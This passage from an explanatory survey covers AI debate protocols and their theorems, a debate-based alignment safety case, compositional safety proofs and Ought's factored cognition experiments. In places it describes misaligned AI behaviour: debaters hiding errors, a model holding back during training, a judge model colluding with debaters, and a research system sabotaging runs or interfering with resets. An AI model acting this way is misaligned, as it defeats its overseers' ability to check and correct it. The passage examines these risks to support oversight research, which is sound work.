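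One commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This works only if the honest debater can explain the suspicion to the judge, and a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to say why. However, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments, so the physics debates do not establish how often obfuscation would work.

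Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted for arguments short enough to search for a single error and for arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many errors. They expect the same limit to apply to iterated amplification. Each of the two main protocols that followed focuses on one of these kinds of argument.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because he can check each step with about as much effort as she spent writing it. The honest debater can therefore win with a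 polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computation.

The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but a more realistic one lets their answers vary. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a group of people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say it is flawed is close enough to three quarters.

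Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the result is to people's answers. If the probability of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount. With K = 5, for example, shifts of at most one percentage point must change the final probability by less than five points.

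The table gives the resources needed for a task of T steps, where l is the length of a question to the judge. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. Both versions let the debaters question separate copies of each other.

| | People's answers never vary | People's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the honest debater | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Time for the judge | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
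| Questions put to people | O(1) | O(K²) |

If K stays the same as tasks get longer, the number of questions put to people also stays the same. This is an impressive result, but the number can still be large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this rarely try to keep the constants low, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, uses different ones. Still, the theorem describes how the required work grows, and a developer could not use it to set a budget.

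The bigger limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. An AI may reach a conclusion through short reasoning that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that translating such reasoning into steps people can judge may make it too long for even the AI to produce. Splitting the argument up during the debate, as Alice and Bob did with the sum, would avoid this but would also bring back obfuscated arguments.

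### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits the problem into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the error. It compares his job to code review, where a reviewer often can't find the bug in a program but can tell which parts look risky and ask for more tests.

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice first answers the original question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

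1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into an answer to the current claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
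4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. The stakes rise each round. If Bob gives a false estimate for a true claim, he must either stick to it until the human judgement contradicts him or change it along the way and be inconsistent. An honest Alice can then win back more than she has lost.

An obfuscated argument now earns Alice very little. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice chooses probably is true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his next estimate will probably be only one point off. To earn more, she would have to know where Bob is badly mistaken.

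But a dishonest Bob can also cast a little doubt on every step of a true argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her conclusion survives small doubts about the subclaims. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them. Now replace z with random answers, z′, drawn in any way that gives each individual answer at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such way of drawing z′,

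P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

For example, suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies find that a drug works, and 66 of them do. To overturn the claim, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong, which makes ρ about 3.9. If a conclusion instead needs all 99 steps of an argument to be true, one wrong step is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 99.

The definition allows errors to occur together. Suppose each of the 66 studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least 17 are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. But if studies tend to go wrong in groups of 17, perhaps because they used the same faulty measurements, the chance can be as high as 39%, even though each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Stability covers this case, since 3.9 times 10% is 39%. It doesn't help if a shared fault makes most of the studies likely to be wrong.

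An early version of the paper used conditional probabilities in this definition, which made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

The corrected theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. In both, d is the number of levels of splitting.

- **If Alice is honest:** suppose that, for all but a fraction γ of questions, she can answer every subclaim correctly, and that for all but a fraction γ her splits are ρ-stable. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
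- **If Alice is dishonest:** for every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin chosen in advance.

The second part does not need stability. If a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it, but Alice can't use instability to benefit from a false one. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the protocol useless for many mathematical proofs, where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

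A debate takes O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) consultations of the debaters' strategies, where n is the length of the question. The number of subclaims, q, has to be small because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The margin η also has to be smaller than the payoff it is added to. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that payoff is at most 1/4,096, so 1/η² is more than 16 million.

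The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that he exists and doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice, but developers would have to hope that training finds him. Even then, the guarantee covers only average performance over many questions, so the answer to any particular question could still be wrong.

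### Theorems from 2026

In October 2026, Li, Xun and Chen, working with Brown-Cohen, removed the averaging in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their version, Alice splits her claim and answers each subclaim herself. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.

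Alice might say that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, so most do. If most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she says that exactly 50 support it, a single error could change the result, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

At each level, Bob's chance of staying on a false claim is at least 1/ρ, so a single debate with d levels catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would then give a 95% chance of catching it. By comparison, splitting every claim into 99 subclaims over five levels would produce about 9.5 billion final claims to check. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are wrong, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. Each debater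 also does best by being honest whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to check an argument reliably if it can see people's answers but not how they reach them. When all q subclaims are essential, ρ equals q and the checker has to go through almost everything. Stability therefore matters beyond one particular protocol. Bob might get around this lower bound if he can use his own problem-solving ability to locate errors, but nobody has found a protocol that shows how.

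All these protocols need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this a weakness in *How to Avoid Debate*, because debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Older theorems let a single untrusted computer prove its results to a weaker one, but they need an exact mathematical description of the procedure, which nobody has for human judgement. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction, ε, of the human answers are wrong. One of their protocols needs only O(1/ε) questions, so a task that can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers needs on the order of a hundred questions, however many judgements the full task involves.

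One suggestion is to make tasks more tolerant of mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce careless mistakes, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most people make.

These theorems are about the judgement threshold and put no limit on what a debate reveals. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to debate, showing that when the honest opponent has limited computing power, no general protocol can keep the solution Alice relies on hidden from the opponent and the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debater who keeps to the task may reveal things that should stay private. If the solution is itself dangerous to know, a debate could reach the right judgement and still do harm by revealing the solution.

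### From theorems to a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI system that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

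1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. The gaps they found became the basis of the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

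One gap is that a model might refuse to explore. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a debater that never uses a particular good counterargument will never learn to use it. Training would then seem finished even though the debater was holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her winnings barely fall, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

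Human error is another gap. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if people reliably fall for the same bad argument, training will teach the debaters to use it. Developers can test judges on mathematics, where they know the answers, but the judges may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can verify. The sketch also uses a model to stand in for the human judges, and that model could misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

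Some questions may not suit step-by-step argument. An experienced researcher may be right about which experiment is worth running but unable to defend the choice one step at a time. A false argument can also pass if it uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because a judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice the change. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this. Buhl and colleagues leave blank the space for evidence on whether real research questions are stable enough.

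The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten in one run is about one in nine million. But a system that makes no errors in nine runs and ten in the tenth has the same average error rate, and it sabotages one run in ten. Buhl and colleagues accept that errors may be coordinated and assume the worst about their effects. They rely on the error rate holding within each run, and on the resets to stop the system from spreading its sabotage over several runs. They note that the system might interfere with the resets, or coordinate across runs without communicating because every run uses the same model.

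*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in industries such as aviation use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but the paper finds that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which starts by limiting what the system can affect and keeps training the system during use.

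Those precautions work only when a few errors can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues expect that this will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Further training can make a system less likely to repeat a mistake, but if a single wrong answer leads a developer to release an unsafe model, the harm may come before anyone can retrain the system.

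## Proofs about whether harmless parts make a harmless whole

The theorems about debate deal with the judgement threshold. A hazard threshold needs different mathematics to work out how much harm the whole task could do if every part stays within its limit.

### Adding up the risks

The answer is simple when harm can arise only inside a part, so that whenever the whole task does harm, at least one of its n parts has done harm. If each part does harm with a probability of at most t, then

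P(the whole does harm) ≤ nt.

This holds even if the parts don't fail independently. If two parts do harm in the same run, adding their probabilities counts that run twice, so the sum may be too high but can't be too low.

With 500 parts and a limit of 0.1% on each, the upper bound on the chance that at least one does harm is 50%. If every part carries the full 0.1% and they fail independently, the actual chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If they all share one fault and always fail together, the chance is only 0.1%, but when they fail, all 500 do harm in the same run. The average number of harmful parts per run is one half in both cases, so the limit controls the average but does not prevent many parts from doing harm at once.

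To keep the total risk at 1%, a developer would have to limit the risk of each of the 500 parts to 0.002%. Cutting the same task into 5,000 parts would lower the limit to 0.0002%, so finer splitting helps only if the risk of each part falls faster than the number of parts grows. Limits this low are also hard to test, because testers would need about 150,000 independent trials without any harm to be 95% confident that one part's rate is below 0.002%. The trials would also have to resemble the part's work within the whole task, since a part that is safe when tested alone may do worse when other parts are working alongside it.

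All this assumes that harm arises only inside parts. Let r be the probability that the whole does harm although no part has done any. Then

P(the whole does harm) ≤ nt + r.

In the wasteful restaurant booking, all the harm was in r, so making the subtasks safer would not have helped. Most theory about combining parts is about when r is zero.

### Capabilities that combine

Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional*, from March 2026, describes one way r can be above zero. It models a system as a set of capabilities with rules for gaining new ones. A rule can require the system to have several capabilities at once before it gains another, which is called a conjunctive dependency. The rules form a directed hypergraph, a graph whose arrows can each start from several points together instead of only one.

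Software that books trips might have two such rules:

- travel dates + flight search → chosen flight
- chosen flight + payment card → ticket

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything a system can reach from A. The calculation starts with A, adds the result of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeats until nothing changes. An agent with the dates and the flight search can reach a chosen flight, but no further. If it also has the card, it can reach a ticket.

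Now suppose the traveller hasn't decided whether to go and has forbidden the software to buy a ticket. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. An agent with the dates and the flight search is safe, and so is an agent with only the card. But if the two agents can use each other's capabilities, they can buy the ticket.

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Here f is forbidden, and the only rule is u₁ + u₂ → f. Then

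cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe. This could not happen if every rule required only one capability, because a group could then reach only things that some member could reach alone.

Under the framework, agents can instead be checked together by looking for minimal unsafe sets in their combined capabilities. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. Taking a capability away never makes a safe set unsafe, so every unsafe set contains a minimal one. In the trip example, the minimal unsafe sets are {ticket}, {chosen flight, card} and {dates, flight search, card}. A group of agents is safe exactly when their combined capabilities contain none of these sets. Checking agents separately is therefore enough only if every minimal unsafe set has a single member. If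 one has two or more, two agents could each pass the check while together holding the whole set.

Checking a particular group is fast. With n capabilities and m rules that each need at most k capabilities, computing the closure takes on the order of n + mk steps. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), confirms that this check is P-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems in P, and running it on many processors in parallel probably can't speed it up dramatically.

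Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. This can't be right unless P = NP. A developer can test a set of ten capabilities with eleven fast calculations, by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure of the nine that remain when each capability is left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be so many. For example, suppose a forbidden capability needs 20 others, and a system can either start with each of the 20 or gain it from either of two alternatives. There are then 3²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or about 3.5 billion.

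Developers can avoid making the list by computing the closure of each combination they actually use. But the calculation covers only rules that somebody has written down, so it misses interactions nobody suspected. The model also cannot directly represent a safeguard, such as a second signature on a payment, because adding a capability in the model can never make a system safer.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Datalog is a database language made of rules like the ones for booking trips, and he calls the connection between such rules and hypergraphs "classical". He claims as new that the two match exactly, so decades of results about Datalog carry over. Spera also has a commercial interest, since he works for Minerva CQ, which makes AI software for customer service, and has written another paper applying the framework to "safe and revenue-aware customer service AI".

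None of this weakens the counterexample, which a reader can check in a minute, but it is a reason to be careful with broad conclusions. Spera remarks, for example, that any system with conjunctive rules will have non-compositional safety. Whether it does depends on what is forbidden. If the traveller allows the software to buy tickets and forbids only cancelling the hotel, which no rule leads to, checking the agents separately is enough. Spera also used records of agents' tasks to estimate how often conjunctive rules occur in practice.

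### Secure machines that leak when connected

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Governments wanted computers that could handle secret and public information together without letting users with low clearance learn the secrets. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a test called non-interference, which a machine passes if removing all the secret inputs leaves the public outputs unchanged. This works for deterministic machines, whose inputs determine their outputs. Researchers needed a more general version for other machines. One such version requires that any sequence of secret inputs could have preceded what a public user sees, so the user can't rule any out.

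Daryl McCullough examined what happens when people connect such machines in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A report he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives a counterexample with two machines, A and B.

Machine A receives secret messages and can send secret messages at any time. At some point it sends the public message "stop", then publicly outputs whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received before stopping was odd or even. A user who reads "odd" learns nothing about the messages A received, because A might have sent an extra one and changed the count. Machine B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives "stop" from outside. Each machine passes the test on its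 own.

If A and B are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A's "stop" goes to B, every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and receive nothing else, both announce "odd". If somebody outside also sends A one secret message, A announces "even" and B announces "odd", so anyone who compares the announcements knows that a secret message came in from outside. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

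A secret message arriving just before "stop" changes what B announces, and B has no time to send another message to hide the change. McCullough's solution was to require a stronger property of each part, restrictiveness, which means that a secret input never affects anything in the machine's state that matters for its later public behaviour. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive machines produces a restrictive machine. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and non-interference are the same property, so non-interference is also preserved when they are connected. The failure occurs only with machines whose inputs do not fully determine their outputs. Most language models are like this in practice, since they usually choose their words partly at random.

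The way the parts are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a machine sends can come back to influence it. They also gave a way to connect machines that preserves non-interference even with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied a wider family of security properties and similarly found that they generally survive when two systems run side by side or in a chain, but generally not when there is feedback. If one AI agent writes, another criticises and the first revises, the system has feedback by design.

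McLean also explains why nobody can establish such a property by inspecting runs one at a time, since whether a machine leaks depends on what else it could have done. For example, a machine that may produce any public output, whatever its secret inputs are, leaks nothing. By chance, it could still behave exactly like a machine that leaks everything by always repeating each secret input as its next public output. A record of that single run couldn't show which machine produced it.

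### Assumptions and guarantees

Spera's and McCullough's results show that a whole can fail a test even when each part passes it alone. Assume-guarantee reasoning, an older method, can still support conclusions about a whole from its parts because it states what each part needs from the others. Each part has a guarantee that holds as long as its surroundings meet some assumption, and the developer has to show that the other parts meet it.

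*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of two processes that find the largest number dividing both a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from a = 12 and b = 18, the second process reduces b to 6, the first reduces a to 6, and both stop at the answer. Suppose the first process instead reads b, pauses, and then subtracts the number it read. On its own, this process is unreliable, because b might change during the pause. But the second process changes b only when b is larger, and the first subtracts only when a is larger, so the number it subtracts is always current. The pair still works if the second process is changed in the same way.

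The basic rule, as Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) present it for two components M₁ and M₂, is:

1. If f holds, M₁ guarantees h.
2. If h holds, M₂ guarantees g.
3. So if f holds, M₁ and M₂ together guarantee g.

In a payments office, f might be that the invoices are genuine, h that a clerk has entered the right amounts, and g that suppliers receive what the firm owes them. The rule saves effort because each component can be analysed separately. But it requires a suitable h, which Namjoshi and Trefler warn can be very difficult to find.

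It is harder to prove that the whole is harmless when two parts depend on each other. Suppose two flatmates each promise not to shout unless the other has already shouted. If both keep the promise, neither ever shouts, because whoever shouted first would break it. But suppose each promises to apologise eventually if the other will too. Both can then keep their promises without either ever apologising.

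Abadi and Lamport show the same thing with two programs that keep copying each other's number, starting from 0. The circular argument correctly proves that both numbers always stay at 0. An argument of the same form would "prove" that both eventually become 1, which is false. The first argument works because a rule like "always 0" can be broken only at a particular moment, and the first program to break it would have to do so while the other's number was still 0, which its guarantee rules out. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, a narrower use of "safety" than in AI. So when parts rely on one another, it is much easier to prove that they will obey a prohibition such as "never spend more than £100", which is a safety property, than that they will fulfil a duty such as "eventually report your mistakes", which is not.

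Circular reasoning also has a limit even where it is valid. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any compositional rule of this kind that never proves a false conclusion will fail to prove some true ones. Developers using such a rule may therefore be unable to prove that a safe system is safe.

Assume-guarantee reasoning handles the forbidden ticket correctly. To prove that the agent with the flight search can't help buy the ticket, a developer would have to assume that no agent working with it has a payment card. The other agent has one, so the proof fails.

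Researchers have begun writing such contracts for AI agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming a separate service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service reports £500 when the true limit is £50, and the agent refunds £400, the agent has met its contract but the company has lost money. The service therefore needs a contract too.

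*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each learning agent assume that the others will keep their obligations. It restricts these obligations to safety properties and certifies the group only if the obligations together imply the goal for the whole system. For example, a speed limit alone would not guarantee that two delivery robots sharing a corridor avoid collisions, because they could still collide while both stayed below walking speed.

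Guarantees about language models usually have to be matters of probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, check that they are well and bring water if they need it. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules. Another checks whether conditions allow the plan, and cancels a visit if the room is closed for a medical procedure. A third controls the robot's movements and stops it when somebody steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

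P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

For 99%, 98% and 97%, this gives at least 94%, the same result as adding up the risks of the parts, since failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% add up to 6%. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies p₁ by the probability that the second guarantee holds when the first does, and then by the probability that the third holds when both others do. Neither formula assumes that the guarantees are independent. But both define the system as safe when all three guarantees hold, so they leave out r, the harm that can happen without breaking a guarantee.

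### Pieces that can't conspire

The same problem arises inside a single model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, though he speaks only for himself. He argues that deception, like all thinking, depends on how a neural network's components interact. People who study the network one neuron at a time could therefore miss deception, because no single neuron can be deceptive. He calls this an extremely bad way to look for it. The pieces have to be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome.

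He suggests that one way to make this precise is to require the pieces to be both simple and independent. Neurons are fairly simple but not independent, because their behavior is correlated. Copies of one language model are not independent either, even when their subtasks are simple.

ARC therefore tries to estimate a model's behaviour by adding up terms that are uncorrelated as far as a careful reasoner can tell. The post illustrates this by estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 53% for the whole range. The alternative is to assume that odd and even are equally common, and that the answer for one number is no guide to the answer for another. The 1,000 checks then give information only about the numbers checked, so the estimate for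 the whole range moves from 50% to about 50.000003%.

Treating evidence this way could give terrible estimates if the assumptions are wrong, according to the post. The reason to do it anyway is that a deceptive model might behave well in every case that people look at but badly elsewhere. The method is far from ready for that use. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network, on average over random weights. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure. His case against checking pieces one at a time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone can find pieces that are safe to check separately.

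### When a limit on each part is enough

For a hazard threshold on each part to keep the whole safe, four conditions have to hold:

1. The developer knows the number of parts, counts the step that joins them as one, and keeps nt below the total risk that is acceptable.
2. Every harm that the whole could do comes from a single part.
3. Each part stays within its limit in the conditions that the other parts create.
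4. The limits continue to hold for as long as the system is in use.

Counting the parts is easy when people fix the split in advance. It is harder when an agent splits its work as it goes, but software can still cap the number of steps.

Ruling out harms that need several parts is much harder. For an ordinary program, a developer can often list what each component can do, such as reading a file or sending a message, and compute what the components could do together. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities or of the rules by which they combine. Agents can also affect one another through ordinary conversation. Bensalem and colleagues cite work in which several agents give another agent pieces of true information that together lead it to a false belief. No single message contains anything a checker would object to. Their own framework covers only one agent, and they consider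 extending it to several the most important next step once the single-agent problems are solved.

The conditions that parts create for one another are also hard to reproduce in a test. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a group of language models can give very different results when the models respond in a different order, and an early judgement can spread through the group whether or not it is right. A failure rate measured for one model alone may therefore not apply inside the group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test for behaviour that emerges from interactions even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Such tests can find harmful interactions, but showing that they are rare would take a great many runs.

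Shared faults affect the calculation in two opposite ways. If all the parts have to work, as in the care-home robot, adding up their risks overstates the total risk when failures overlap. Bensalem and colleagues worry that a developer might then be unable to certify a system that is safe enough. But if one part checks another for mistakes, a shared fault makes the system more dangerous. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of cases and a reviewer misses 1% of mistakes. Harm gets through once in 10,000 cases if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to what caused the mistake, but once in 100 if the reviewer is a copy of the model and the same cases mislead both.

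Finally, the failure rates are difficult to estimate. Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on what came before, so 1,000 steps from one long run are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. Bensalem and colleagues discuss several methods that tolerate some dependence, but say that nobody has yet extended them to this problem. The rates can also change as an agent meets new situations. If developers replace the underlying model, they can keep the contracts but must measure all the rates again, which takes another 150,000 trials per part for a limit of 0.002%.

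## Experiments in which people judge or do the parts

Iterated amplification assumes that people can split a hard question into parts that others can answer separately. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far this is possible, and the first experiment on amplification did not test it, because a short program took the place of the person. Since 2018, several groups have tested people directly on tasks that are difficult but not dangerous, such as reading comprehension, programming puzzles and summarising novels. Their results therefore bear only on the judgement threshold. They can show how well people judge small parts, but not whether splitting a dangerous task makes it less dangerous.

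### Ought's isolated workers

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called its version of the idea factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led it, explained the design in a talk, *Factored Cognition* (2018). A person receives a question and has perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. They can take notes, answer, or ask subquestions, which go to other people who see no other part of the problem. A question can link to something large, such as a book, so nobody has to copy it out.

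Stuhlmüller pointed out that people working this way could carry out any procedure that a computer can, so if they fail to solve a problem, it is because they can't find a suitable procedure by putting short tasks together. He expected the most trouble with problems that people usually solve by learning new concepts over a long time. For example, an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook would be hard because nobody can learn the first half of the book in 15 minutes.

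In late 2018, Ought tried the method, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In most sessions they had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Ought (2018) reported that questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few.

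The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write. It also planned to let some participants see all the background and directly answer the subquestions that would reveal least about decomposition. This saves time, but the experiment then tests decomposition only on the other subquestions. Ought thought that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

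### Programming in relay

Ought tried a looser arrangement between September and November 2018, which Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a shared program, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

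The 48 hours allowed an average of only 72 minutes per problem, so this result is less poor than it looks. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the time would have been barely enough for many of the problems even without handovers. Some players also could not have solved the problems alone. The researchers made no rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

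The longest chain involved 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. When the last player finished, their program still had a mistake in a single line. The program was too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake easily in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Good splitting therefore helped, but someone had to use part of a turn to prepare the job for a stranger. Self-contained jobs also don't help with a fault like the one in the long chain, because finding a fault often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

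Goldhaber wrote afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software. Ought did not continue the relay, and its next experiments used trees of separate questions. People can answer these questions without working through a long shared history, so the relay is weak evidence about this method.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people do tasks in parts to having them judge answers in parts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task had to be split into an enormous number of small pieces. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, people can use those answers and split only the checking, which is often easier than producing the answer, as with a Sudoku. Judgements of which answer is better can also be used to train an AI that can't imitate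 people exactly.

In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album without reading the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions but read no more than 650 characters. Each question went to a new judge, who also received one honest and one dishonest answer and had to choose between them in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review, so the judges could rely on the quotations.

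Ought hoped that players would discover good strategies by competing, but many of their strategies depended on the rules of the game or on features of music reviews. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as debaters do. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

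*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes Ought's last test, which was simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert had to be at least 90% sure which). The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought combined the estimates of several judges and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

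The analysis covered 2,722 judgements. The table compares this method with two simpler ones, using about 50 claims, roughly half of them true.

| What the judges saw | Claims accepted | True claims among those accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 11 | 9 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 11 | 10 | 69% |

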